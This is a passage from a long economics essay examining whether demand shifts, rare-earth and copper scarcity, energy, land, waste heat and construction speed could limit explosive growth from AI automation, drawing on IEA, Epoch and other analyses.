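- There are buyers for the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

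The second assumption fails if people shift their spending to personal services, work too messy to automate, or goods that need scarce materials. The fourth is about whether more compute always increases output.

In a blog post, Trammell defines real consumption growth as the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. By this definition, growth slows when spending shifts towards slower-growing goods. Suppose automated goods grow by 30% a year and everything else by 1%, and each starts with half of all spending. Growth is then 15.5%. If the two are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, automated goods make up only 10% of spending after about nine years, and growth has fallen to 3.9%, even though the production of automated goods is still growing by 30% a year.

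Electricity and printing followed this pattern. They transformed the economy, then became cheap and stopped driving growth. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle notes that electricity generation is only about 2% of the British economy and printing 0.5%. She expects the same to happen to AI, with more value coming from human relationships.

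The strongest reply is that automation will also create new things to buy. Forethought made this argument six months before Moll and Imas published their post, in a discussion of labour's long-run share of income. Its example is an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors created cars, smartphones and many other products. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soft-drink sales in 1940 to under 20% today, as rivals introduced many new drinks rather than just producing more of one alternative.

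If new products keep automated goods at half of spending in the example above, growth stays at 15.5%. On Patel's podcast, Imas agrees that labour's share could fall to zero if machines provide enough new kinds of goods and the human sector doesn't do the same.

Forethought adds that human services take up customers' time. A concert competes with everything else people could do that evening, so better machine-made entertainment could make many concerts unattractive even if they were free. Spending may also move to things that are neither automated nor human, such as natural beaches or historical artefacts. This shift would reduce labour's share without restoring fast growth, so it answers only part of Moll and Imas's argument.

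Historical evidence partly supports both sides. According to Forethought, a study by Joachim Hubmer finds that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Yet labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because technology has created more uses for capital. The new products behind this shift arrived over decades, whereas Moll and Imas are mostly concerned with the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth in that period would require new automated products to appear much faster than they have in the past.

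Some models predict very fast growth even when tasks are complementary. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. But the model combines all tasks into a single output, so consumers can't move their spending away from what AI produces. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work and labour's share falling from 60% to 45%.

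The price of compute is an early sign of whether new uses are keeping up with supply. For decades the price of computation halved about every 18 months, which Trammell interprets as a sign that people were running out of valuable uses for it. But Patel observes that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though there is far more compute and newer chips are better. AI has evidently created valuable new uses for compute, but three years of rising demand during an investment boom doesn't show whether people would still find enough uses for 1,000 times as much.

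## Are rare earths and other minerals a binding limit?

Rare earths are the only example Thompson and colleagues give of a scarce input that might hold back growth after AGI. Some have been very hard to buy outside China since 2025, and a few factories have stopped production. The main cause is that few companies outside China can refine them, so the shortage is of refining plants and skills, not ore. A fully automated economy could build the plants, but it might still run short of minerals after decades of very fast growth. Copper would probably be a bigger problem then than rare earths.

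### What do companies use rare earths for?

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemical properties, including neodymium, dysprosium, yttrium and cerium. Most aren't especially rare, and cerium is about as common in the Earth's crust as copper. But they seldom form rich deposits, and they occur mixed together, so refiners need a long series of chemical steps to separate them.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them working at high temperatures. These magnets let a small motor produce a lot of force, which makes them useful in electric cars and robots. Many wind turbine generators also use them.

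Finished chips contain hardly any rare earths, but chip factories depend on them. Manufacturers carve circuits with plasma, which also wears away the inside of the carving machine. They coat some of the machine's parts with an oxide of yttrium, a rare earth, so that loose particles don't fall onto the chips. Yttrium also helps protect turbine blades from heat in jet engines and gas-fired power stations.

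Governments often worry about gallium, germanium and copper for the same reasons as rare earths, although none of the three is a rare earth. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Gallium is mainly a by-product of aluminium production, and germanium of zinc production, so their supply ultimately depends on how much ore companies process for aluminium and zinc. Copper is in nearly all electrical equipment, from chips to power lines.

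### How much is there?

World mine output in 2025 was 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides, according to *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey data summary (Johnston, 2026).

| Country | Mine output in 2025 (tonnes) | Reserves (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 270,000 | 44 million |
| United States | 51,000 | 1.9 million |
| Australia | 29,000 | 6.3 million |
| Burma | 22,000 | No estimate |
| Brazil | 2,000 | 11 million |
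| World | 390,000 | Over 75 million |

At this rate, today's reserves would last more than 190 years.

China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and has an even larger share of the later stages of production. According to the IEA, China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made 94% of the magnets. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the capacity to separate the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium.

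The rare earth market is tiny compared with the world economy. American mines produced rare earth concentrate worth $240 million in 2025, and world output at the same value per tonne would be worth $1.8 billion. Refined products cost more, but even at $69 a kilogram, the average price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide that year, world output would have been worth only $27 billion, or about 0.02% of the world economy. The true figure is lower because cerium and lanthanum make up much of the output and cost less than $2 a kilogram.

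Copper is a much larger market. The world mines more than 20 million tonnes a year, worth over $200 billion at $10,000 a tonne.

### Three kinds of scarcity

A mineral can be scarce because the ground contains a finite amount, because miners have to turn to poorer ore, or because a few producers control refining. Only the amount in the ground is fixed, like M in the running example.

A mineral's reserves include only the known ore that companies can extract profitably today, not all the ore in the ground. They grow when prices rise, technology improves or geologists find new deposits. In 1970, the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted more than twice as much, and reserves are now close to a billion tonnes.

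The top kilometre of rock under the world's land contains roughly tens of trillions of tonnes of rare earths, several hundred thousand times the reserves. Metals also aren't destroyed by use, so they can be recycled. The IEA expects that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050.

Poorer ore makes a metal more expensive without setting a fixed limit. To get a tonne of copper, a mine has to process 50 tonnes of ore that is 2% copper, a grade many American mines worked a century ago, or 200 tonnes of ore that is 0.5% copper. Ordinary rock is about 0.006% copper, so a mine would have to process almost 17,000 tonnes of it. In Restrepo's terms, the compute needed to obtain copper would rise a great deal but stay finite for as long as there was ordinary rock to mine. The energy needed would rise by a larger factor than the tonnage, because copper in ordinary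 rock is bound up in minerals that are much harder to break down.

Control of refining has little to do with geology. China's share of the world's production of sintered magnets, the main type of rare-earth magnet, rose from about half in 2005 to 94%. In 2023 it banned exports of refining technology to try to keep this lead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Prices also show that the current shortage depends little on the amount of ore. On 17 November 2026, yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

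Thompson and colleagues describe rare earths as something that human work cannot readily make. People can't make neodymium atoms, but they can mine neodymium and separate it from other metals. Mining and separation are tasks like any others on Restrepo's list, so AI and machines could do them after full automation. Some of the obstacles are gaps in knowledge, which AI may be good at filling. The IEA says companies outside China lack both data on how best to separate the elements and practical experience of making magnets to industrial standards.

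Other obstacles would remain, because specialised equipment can take years to arrive and refineries need energy, acid and somewhere safe to put radioactive waste. Acid can also run short. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) describes how war in the Middle East disrupted exports of sulphur, which companies use to make acid for producing rare earths and copper.

### The price spike of 2010–2011

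In July 2010, China cut its rare-earth export quotas for the year by about 40%. Two months later, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, Japanese importers reported that shipments had stopped. The price of neodymium oxide rose from about $20 a kilogram in early 2010 to over $300 in mid-2011, and cerium oxide went from about $5 to over $100.

By the end of 2012, both prices had lost most of their gains, even though new mines had added little to supply. Much of the adjustment came from users. Glassmakers recycled cerium polishing powder, oil refiners switched to catalysts with less lanthanum, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. Japan's government also worked with industry to save materials, and the IEA reports that the country's total rare-earth demand fell 30% below its 2010 level.

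The fall in prices hurt the new suppliers. Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. That year, China ended its export quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Users had shown that they could substitute quickly, but most of the world's refining stayed in China, so China could restrict exports again.

### The export controls of 2025

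In April 2025, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and of magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers in Europe, the United States and elsewhere had to cut production or close plants temporarily. Shipments recovered after China issued licences, but in October it announced much broader controls, which would have covered foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended these a month later as part of a deal with the United States.

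| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Broader rare-earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users (2024) | In force |
| Tighter controls on dual-use goods for Japan (January 2026) | In force |

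The suspensions are short. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the latest two-month extension for rare earths, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports the one for gallium and germanium.

The effects now differ greatly between countries and metals. China exported a record quantity of magnets in the first half of 2026 but held back supplies to the United States and Japan (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*). In August, shipments to the United States were 13% lower than a year earlier.

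Yttrium is the most severe case. In *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, Wang Runlian (王润莲, 2026) reports that China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japanese companies bought more from South Korea and the United States, but total imports still fell by about 70%. By September, the average import price was 64 times its level a year earlier.

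Two North American companies that make protective coatings had to pause some production, and one of them turned away smaller customers to save its remaining yttrium for engine manufacturers. The disruption hasn't spread far beyond such companies yet. The Japanese chipmaker Kioxia and the engine-parts supplier IHI said their production had not been affected. But larger companies often hold stocks, so a longer shortage could still reach them.

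These figures roughly imply a short-run elasticity of substitution of 0.3 for yttrium. The price rose 64-fold, or six doublings, and imports fell by about 18% for each doubling. The true elasticity may be lower, because companies could draw on stocks and so may have cut their use by less than their imports. Elasticity may also rise over time, as it did after 2010, when users had longer to redesign their products.

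New supply has been slower to arrive. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with the Australian miner Lynas in 2011 to reduce Japan's dependence on China, but first imported dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Malaysian plant only in October 2025. Lynas plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. USA Rare Earth's demonstration plant in Colorado delivered its first yttrium oxide to a customer in November 2026.

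Progress has been faster with the two most widely used rare earths. According to *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi* (Gleason, 2026), American output of the two has more than tripled since early 2025 and now meets 42% of the country's demand. The US government has also guaranteed MP Materials, the current owner of Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, which protects it from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp.

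### Why can such a cheap input matter?

The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) estimates that rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a magnet but less than 1% of a vehicle's value. A carmaker would rather pay ten times the usual price for rare earths than stop making cars, but if it can't get them at all, it may lose the value of the whole car. This is why the IEA calculates that China's October 2025 controls, if fully implemented, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure is the value of the exposed production, not a forecast of losses, since companies could keep making some of these products with stocks and substitutes.

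For a small shock, the effect on the economy depends only on how much people spend on the input. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a 1% improvement in an industry's productivity raises GDP by an amount equal to 1% of the industry's sales. The same rule applies to the supply of an input, as in the earlier example of land. If spending on rare earths is 0.02% of GDP, losing 10% of the supply should reduce GDP by about 0.002%.

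Hulten's theorem uses the input's share before the shock, but a large shock can change that share. When σ is below 1, an input takes a larger share of spending as it becomes scarcer, so each further loss reduces output more than the one before. In another 2019 paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi calculate that allowing for this roughly triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

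The table applies the CES formula to rare earths, with a weight of 0.02% and all other inputs held constant.

| Loss of rare-earth supply | Fall in output by Hulten's theorem | Fall if σ = 0.3 | Fall if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 1.8% | 74% |

With σ = 0.3, losing 90% of the supply does about 100 times as much damage as Hulten's theorem predicts, and rare earths' share of spending rises from 0.02% to about 4%. The 74% loss in the last column is unrealistic, because a real economy would quickly redesign its products or give up the least valuable ones.

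The same thing happens if the supply stays constant while the rest of the economy grows. With σ = 0.3, after a 10-fold increase in labour and compute, output would be less than 2% below where it would otherwise be. After a 100-fold increase, output would be only 37 times its starting level, close to the ceiling of 38. An economy could therefore grow for a long time without any sign that rare earths would become a limit. But this calculation assumes that nobody opens another mine or refinery, and building them would take only a small part of the economy's resources.

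### Over what period do minerals bind?

Over a few months or years, a shortage of refined minerals can limit production in particular industries, because companies can't build a refinery quickly and may need time to find a substitute. Stockpiles could cover much of this period cheaply. The IEA estimates a net operating cost of about $200 million for storing a year's worth of the magnet materials that countries outside China import.

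Over ten years, the limit depends mostly on how much governments and companies invest. The IEA estimates that for countries outside China to meet their projected 2035 demand without Chinese supplies, they would need to double their mining capacity, quadruple their refining and increase magnet production sixfold, on top of expansions already planned at existing projects. Mining needs the smallest increase, so ore is not the main bottleneck. The total cost would be about $60 billion, or roughly 0.005% of world output each year. The IEA projects that the largest refining country's share will fall from 85% in 2025 to 70% by 2035 if current projects finish on time.

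These projections assume ordinary economic growth, but a fully automated economy might need minerals much faster. It could build mines and refineries faster, but it would also use up the best ore sooner. If rare-earth mining grew by 3% a year, today's reserves would last about 65 years. If it grew by 30% a year, they would last about 15 years, and copper reserves would last about 10 years with the same growth in mining. At that rate, even the rare earths in the top kilometre of the Earth's land would be gone in under 70 years.

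Nobody would mine this way for long, because rising prices would lead people to recycle more and use less metal in each product. But growth of 30% a year would make the economy about 2,600 times larger in 30 years, so these savings would have to be enormous to keep mining near its current level. Otherwise, miners would have to process ever larger amounts of ordinary rock, and the supply of metal would depend on how much energy they had.

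## How far and how fast can energy and space expand?

An economy that mined ordinary rock would need far more energy than today's, and more land for its power plants, factories and data centres. The world could probably increase its energy use tens of times, and perhaps a hundredfold, before land or heat became a serious limit. At ordinary growth rates that would take more than a century, but a fully automated economy might do it in under 20 years. The power shortages that now delay American data centres come from slow construction, since the country has plenty of sunlight and land.

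### How much energy and land are there?

Erdil and Besiroglu compare the energy and land people use now with the amounts available on Earth. They put world energy use at 40 terawatts (trillion watts) and the sunlight hitting the Earth at 44,000 terawatts, which leaves room for roughly a thousandfold increase. Built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold, or very roughly a hundredfold.

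Erdil and Besiroglu's energy figures imply that human energy use equals 0.09% of the sunlight reaching Earth, but the correct share is about 0.01%, which they give later in the same paper. The world uses about 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) a year, an average of 19 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. The first calculation overstates energy use by a factor of two and understates sunlight by a factor of four. Figures in the appendix to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, also imply 0.01%.

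Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use today, but land limits how much of it they can collect. A large solar farm in a sunny place produces about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. At that rate, supplying all of today's energy would take 1.9 million square kilometres, more than all the built-up land in the world. The area needed would actually be smaller, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. Solar farms on all of the world's barren land, about 28 million square kilometres, would supply roughly 15 times today's energy use. Covering all the habitable land as well would add another 50 times today's use, but would leave no room for farms, forests or cities.

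Better panels, packed closely together, would produce more. But even if 20%-efficient panels covered all of Earth's land, they would supply less than 300 times today's energy use.

Built-up land is a less rigid limit, since a company can add floors to a factory without buying more land. Nuclear power also needs very little land for the energy it produces. But if an economy relied on it, heat would become the main problem.

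### Why waste heat limits energy use

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace, a car or a computer. The Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets warmer.

Today's energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the 240 watts per square metre that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If energy use grew a hundredfold and all of it came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, the extra heat would be nearly 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has about the same effect, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by around 3°C. A thousandfold increase in energy use would warm it by about 10°C even without the feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that make warming worse.

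Solar power usually adds less heat, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. But bright desert sand reflects about a third of the sunlight, while a dark panel reflects much less and turns about a fifth into electricity. The extra sunlight the panel absorbs is then similar in amount to the electricity it generates, so a solar farm in a bright desert may heat the planet about as much as a nuclear plant with the same output.

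*GATE* includes a heat limit for computers. By default, they can use no more than 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off each year, which is roughly a hundred times the energy people use today for all purposes. The limit is gradual:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q/C),

where Q is the compute that companies have installed and C is the cap. When Q is 1% of the cap, 99% of the compute is usable. When Q equals the cap, only half is, and installing more hardware adds less and less.

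### How much compute could the Earth support?

*GATE* caps computation at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, or about 6 × 10^30 a second. It assumes chips that perform 4 × 10^15 operations per joule, hundreds of times more than today's.

Erdil and Besiroglu think 10^40 operations a year would be physically possible on Earth, which is 50 times the cap. With the same chips, this would take about half the sunlight that reaches the planet, so it would either require much better chips or make the Earth very hot. They calculate that this much computation could run 10^17 virtual workers, over ten million times the world's population. But if each worker also needed as much energy for other purposes as a person uses now, the number of workers could grow only 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

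Restrepo cites an eventual computing capacity of 10^54 operations a second, about 3 × 10^21 times Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the Earth. With the chips that *GATE* assumes, this would take the combined power output of about 650 billion Suns, more than all the stars in the Milky Way produce. Better chips would need less energy, but reaching this capacity would still require people or machines to settle a great deal of space.

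Much less compute than that would make labour's share of income tiny, and the Earth would be big enough to support it. Restrepo's upper limit on the share is H/(Q + H), where Q is the available compute and H is the compute needed to replace all human work. Even with the highest estimate of H, 10^28 operations a second, labour's share would be below 0.2% if Q reached 6 × 10^30.

This depends on how efficient the chips are. Today's chips perform roughly 10^12 to 10^13 operations per joule, depending on arithmetic precision, so the same energy would allow only about 1.6 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^28 operations a second. Labour's maximum share would then range from less than 1% to about 86%, depending mostly on H, which could be as low as 10^25.

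### How quickly would growth reach these limits?

If use grows at 30% a year, it reaches a hundred times its current level in about 18 years, compared with 156 years at 3%. The table gives the time to reach each limit if energy use or built-up land grows as fast as the economy.

| Limit | Multiple of current use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
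| Solar farms on all barren land | 15 | 92 | 10 | 4 |
| Buildings on all habitable land | 67 | 142 | 16 | 6 |
| Waste heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 | 156 | 18 | 7 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,000 | 308 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's entire output | 20 trillion | Over 1,000 | 117 | 44 |

At high growth rates, a mistake about the size of a limit has little effect on when growth reaches it. If the Earth could support ten times as much energy use as expected, energy use growing at 30% a year would reach the higher limit about nine years later.

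Expanding into space would put off the limits, but it can't support exponential growth forever, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume of space that people could reach from Earth grows at most with the cube of time. If they set out at nearly the speed of light, this volume could be growing by 3% a year after a century and by 0.3% a year after a thousand years.

Erdil and Besiroglu mainly ask whether growth will exceed 30% a year at some point this century, and for that question a hundredfold margin is reassuring. They also note that growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and that one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way. Treating this as the typical frequency, they get a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates tenfold. They think the true chance that a fixed input would prevent such growth is substantially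 lower, partly because land and energy are so far from their limits.

Restrepo's propositions are about the long run, where the same margin is much less reassuring. Eighteen years of 30% growth would transform the world, but if energy then stopped growing and nothing could replace it, output would not stay proportional to compute.

### How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

These dates assume that nothing limits how fast the economy can build power plants and factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly the American economy could expand if machines did all the work but production methods stayed the same.

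As a small example of the method, suppose that one machine can make one new machine a year, using 0.1 units of energy, and that a power plant supplying 1 unit of energy a year consists of 5 machines. An economy with 150 machines can use 100 to make new machines and 50 to supply the 10 units of energy they need. It makes 100 new machines a year, so if 15 old ones wear out in that time, the stock grows by 57%.

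If power plants need twice as many machines for the same energy, the economy has to use 75 machines in power plants and only 75 to make new machines. Growth falls to 40%. Needing more machines for each unit of energy slows growth but doesn't stop it, because the economy can always build more power plants.

Output in this example has no ceiling because the economy can produce every input. If one input were scarce, it would limit output, since the inputs come in fixed proportions. With every input producible, doubling all the machines doubles the output of new machines, so the growth rate stays the same however large the economy gets. This is constant returns over accumulable inputs, which Restrepo's model also has for labour and compute.

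Binder calculates the fastest rate at which 398 American industries could grow together if they invested their whole output, using official tables of what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it has. The economy also has to build the robots and computers that replace workers. The central estimate is $30,000 for a robot's body, plus enough compute to match the human brain.

The next table adds the complications one at a time. It assumes that factories run day and night, with breaks for maintenance.

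| What the calculation includes | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of output | 2.2 years |

If robots and compute cost ten times as much, the second figure rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Labour costs have a limited effect because metals, machinery and construction make up most of the investment. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimates that automated factories could replicate themselves about once a year with current technology.

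The allowance for energy looks too small. Companies would have to replace oil early on, because building a second capital stock as large as today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels. According to Binder, running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would increase the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before counting delays and consumption. Nuclear power would increase it to 1.4 years. The table has only 1.0 years at this stage, which is about right for solar power without batteries. A real grid would combine several sources and might need less storage, but it would also need transmission lines, which the calculation leaves out.

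### Why the first doubling of energy takes longer

A doubling time of about a year applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals for this, and Binder finds that the transition would take several years.

Energy is the slowest of the important industries to expand. Production of machinery and metals could double within months, because these industries are now small compared with the rest of the economy, which can quickly shift resources to them. Energy production is already large, and power plants require a lot of equipment for what they produce. Even if the economy invested everything beyond today's consumption and ran all its plants day and night, energy production would take about 2.4 years to double, or 4.3 years if plants kept their present schedules.

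With half-year construction delays and half of output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running day and night. The second takes 2.3 years, because by then the economy has many more factories that make equipment for power plants.

### What the study leaves out

The calculation sets no limit on land and ignores waste heat. It includes the rising cost of poorer ores, but otherwise assumes that the economy can produce more of every input. Permits and disputes over new power lines affect the result only if they lengthen construction times. The calculation also assumes that machines can already do all the work and that investors want to build as much as possible.

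Other assumptions make the estimate too low. One is that production methods never improve, and another is that companies keep using methods suited to today's expensive labour even after labour becomes cheap. According to a response posted with Forethought's podcast episode on the study, the study shows that such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This seems right, since the study calculates how fast growth could be and doesn't predict what people will choose to do.

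Leaving out land and heat makes little difference to the first few doublings. If world energy production doubled after about four years and then every 2.2 years, it would be a hundred times today's level after about 17 years. The economy would have grown enormously by then, but waste heat or the land for solar farms would be a serious constraint, and the study's growth rate would no longer apply.

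Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources won't be the bottleneck, because people have always got around shortages by using resources more efficiently, finding substitutes or mining more. But they did so while the economy grew by a few per cent a year. A hundredfold expansion in 17 years would leave much less time to adapt.

### The cost of building quickly

*GATE* takes a different approach to the speed of construction. It has no fixed delay before new capital becomes useful, but building faster costs more. For machines and buildings, the formula is

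cost = x + x²/2,

where x is the new capital that companies add in a year. Both x and the cost are fractions of the existing capital stock. Adding 10% to the stock costs 10.5% of its value, so companies waste very little. Doubling it in a year costs 150%.

Compute is much harder to expand quickly, because chips come from a complicated supply chain and a new chip factory takes about two years to build. With the default settings, the formula for compute is

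cost = [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1]/8.

| New capacity added in a year | Cost per unit of machines and buildings (slow expansion = 1) | Cost per unit of compute (slow expansion = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |

The model also assumes that 30% of compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so companies have to add 30% to keep the stock constant and 60% to make it grow by 30%.

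*GATE* overstates the cost of building quickly in its model when it explains the first formula. It says that a company investing 100% of its capital stock in a year would lose around 70% of the money to this cost, but the formula gives a loss of 27%.

Costs like these slow growth permanently but don't stop it. In Korinek and Suh's calibration without a scarce input, capital grows by 18% a year. If we add the cost formula for machines and buildings and people invest the same share of output, growth falls to about 15%. It stays there because the cost depends on how fast capital grows, not on how much there is.

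*GATE* can also include a fixed input such as land, with a weight of up to 0.3 in the production function. The default weight is zero, so unless users change it, the heat limit on computers is the model's only natural resource constraint.

### What is holding up data centres now?

The construction of American data centres gives some idea of how fast companies can expand computing and power when they have plenty of money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together invested $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that the five companies are likely to invest more than $800 billion in 2026.

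The paper estimates that companies will complete data centres with a total power demand of 183 gigawatts (billion watts) by 2032, and another 118 gigawatts later. This would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of American GDP a year. Railway construction, the largest of the earlier investment booms, took 2.4% of GDP a year between 1865 and 1890. If the data centres completed by 2032 ran constantly at full power, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, slightly more than all American homes use now.

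The country had about 50 gigawatts of data centres in early 2026 and was building another 36, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. City Journal (2025) reports that companies built nearly 7 gigawatts in 2024, about twice as much as in 2023. Completing 183 gigawatts in the eight years to 2032 would take an average of 23 gigawatts a year. To reach that 183-gigawatt total, companies would have to build about 26% more each year, starting from the 7 gigawatts they built in 2024.

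They may well build less. Marex's *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), a report from a financial services company, says that many large projects face delays of several years because of permits, grid connections, equipment and a lack of workers, and calls some of the announced capacity "bragawatts". Developers also ask for more grid connections than they need. Brookings' *Boom or bust* quotes a former Google engineering director who estimates that there are five to ten times as many requests as data centres being built. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) also says that some requests are speculative or duplicates.

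Electricity is usually the main constraint. Companies can train AI models far from the people who will use them, so they can choose places where land is cheap. But Van Nieuwerburgh writes that in many of these places, getting permits and a grid connection takes several years. A former Microsoft vice-president of energy told Brookings that developers need land where they can expect power within 18 to 24 months.

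Power lines and substations are a small part of the cost of a data centre. A typical 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment and only $0.4 billion on extra power infrastructure. But a shortage of a cheap input can delay a much more expensive product, as with rare earths in cars. A developer would happily pay double for a grid connection that arrived a year earlier.

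Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. Krugman, in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, writes that Elon Musk installed highly polluting generators for a data centre in Memphis because the grid had no power to spare. Such generators can substitute for grid power, but they are expensive and unpopular.

### Slow supply and fixed supply

If companies keep offering to pay for grid connections, utilities will eventually build more power lines. But nobody can increase the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface without causing other problems, so that supply is fixed. A shortage of grid connections can still look like a shortage of land or sunlight, because in either case a company can't get what it needs this year at any reasonable price.

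In Restrepo's model, inputs that expand slowly belong in the same category as compute because the economy can accumulate them, but they still limit growth. In the earlier example with computing and energy, if computing grows by 50% a year but energy by only 20%, output eventually grows by 20% a year and the extra computing is worth very little.

High profits can also last longer when an input is fixed than when it is only slow to expand. If power plants are slow to build, the owners of existing ones earn high profits for a few years, until new plants open and prices fall. The owners of a fixed input can keep their gains for as long as demand keeps growing.

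Most of the obstacles to building data centres today are inputs whose supply can grow, but only slowly. Machines could relieve the shortage of electricians and build transformers around the clock, although faster construction won't help much if a project waits years for a permit. The present shortages are therefore good evidence that the first years of an AI boom will be slower than companies hope, but we can learn little or nothing from them about the limits on an economy a hundred times larger.

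When supply grows slowly, it also takes longer to reach the fixed limits. If difficulty building power plants held growth in energy use to 15% a year instead of 30%, a hundredfold increase would take 33 years instead of 18.

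## Can better technology make up for scarce inputs?

An economy with a fixed supply of copper can keep growing if engineers learn to make more from each tonne, or if new ideas make all its inputs more productive. Once AI does the research, new ideas could make up for the scarcity of an input that is fairly easy to replace, and growth could even accelerate. If the input is hard to replace, growth would eventually slow unless research became much better at getting more from each unit of it.

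### Can output last when a resource runs out?

Land and sunlight are fixed in supply but don't run out. Oil does, so people must eventually use less of it every year. In 1974, soon after oil prices soared, Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal published separate papers working out the conditions under which an economy could survive this decline.

Solow assumed a constant population, no improvement in technology and machines that never wear out. He also assumed that output is Cobb-Douglas, with an exponent of a on capital and b on the resource. He showed that people can keep consuming a constant amount forever if a is larger than b.

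To see why, suppose people invest the same amount every year, so that the capital stock is eventually proportional to time, t. Keeping output constant then takes an amount of the resource proportional to 1/t^(a/b) each year. The total over all future years is finite only if a/b is greater than 1.

If machines do all the work in the running example, a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, so a/b is 19 and the economy passes easily. But it passes because these weights let an economy that doubles its machines produce the same output with about 1/524,000 (1/2^19) as much of the scarce input, which is hard to believe if that input is copper or energy.

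Wear also changes the result. If a fixed fraction of machines wears out each year, a growing stock needs more and more replacements. Constant output can't supply them forever, so the economy needs better technology.

Stiglitz included improving technology and a growing population in his model. He found that an economy can sustain its output per person if technology improves faster than the resource's weight times the rate of population growth. With a weight of 5% and population growth of 1% a year, technology has to improve by more than 0.05% a year.

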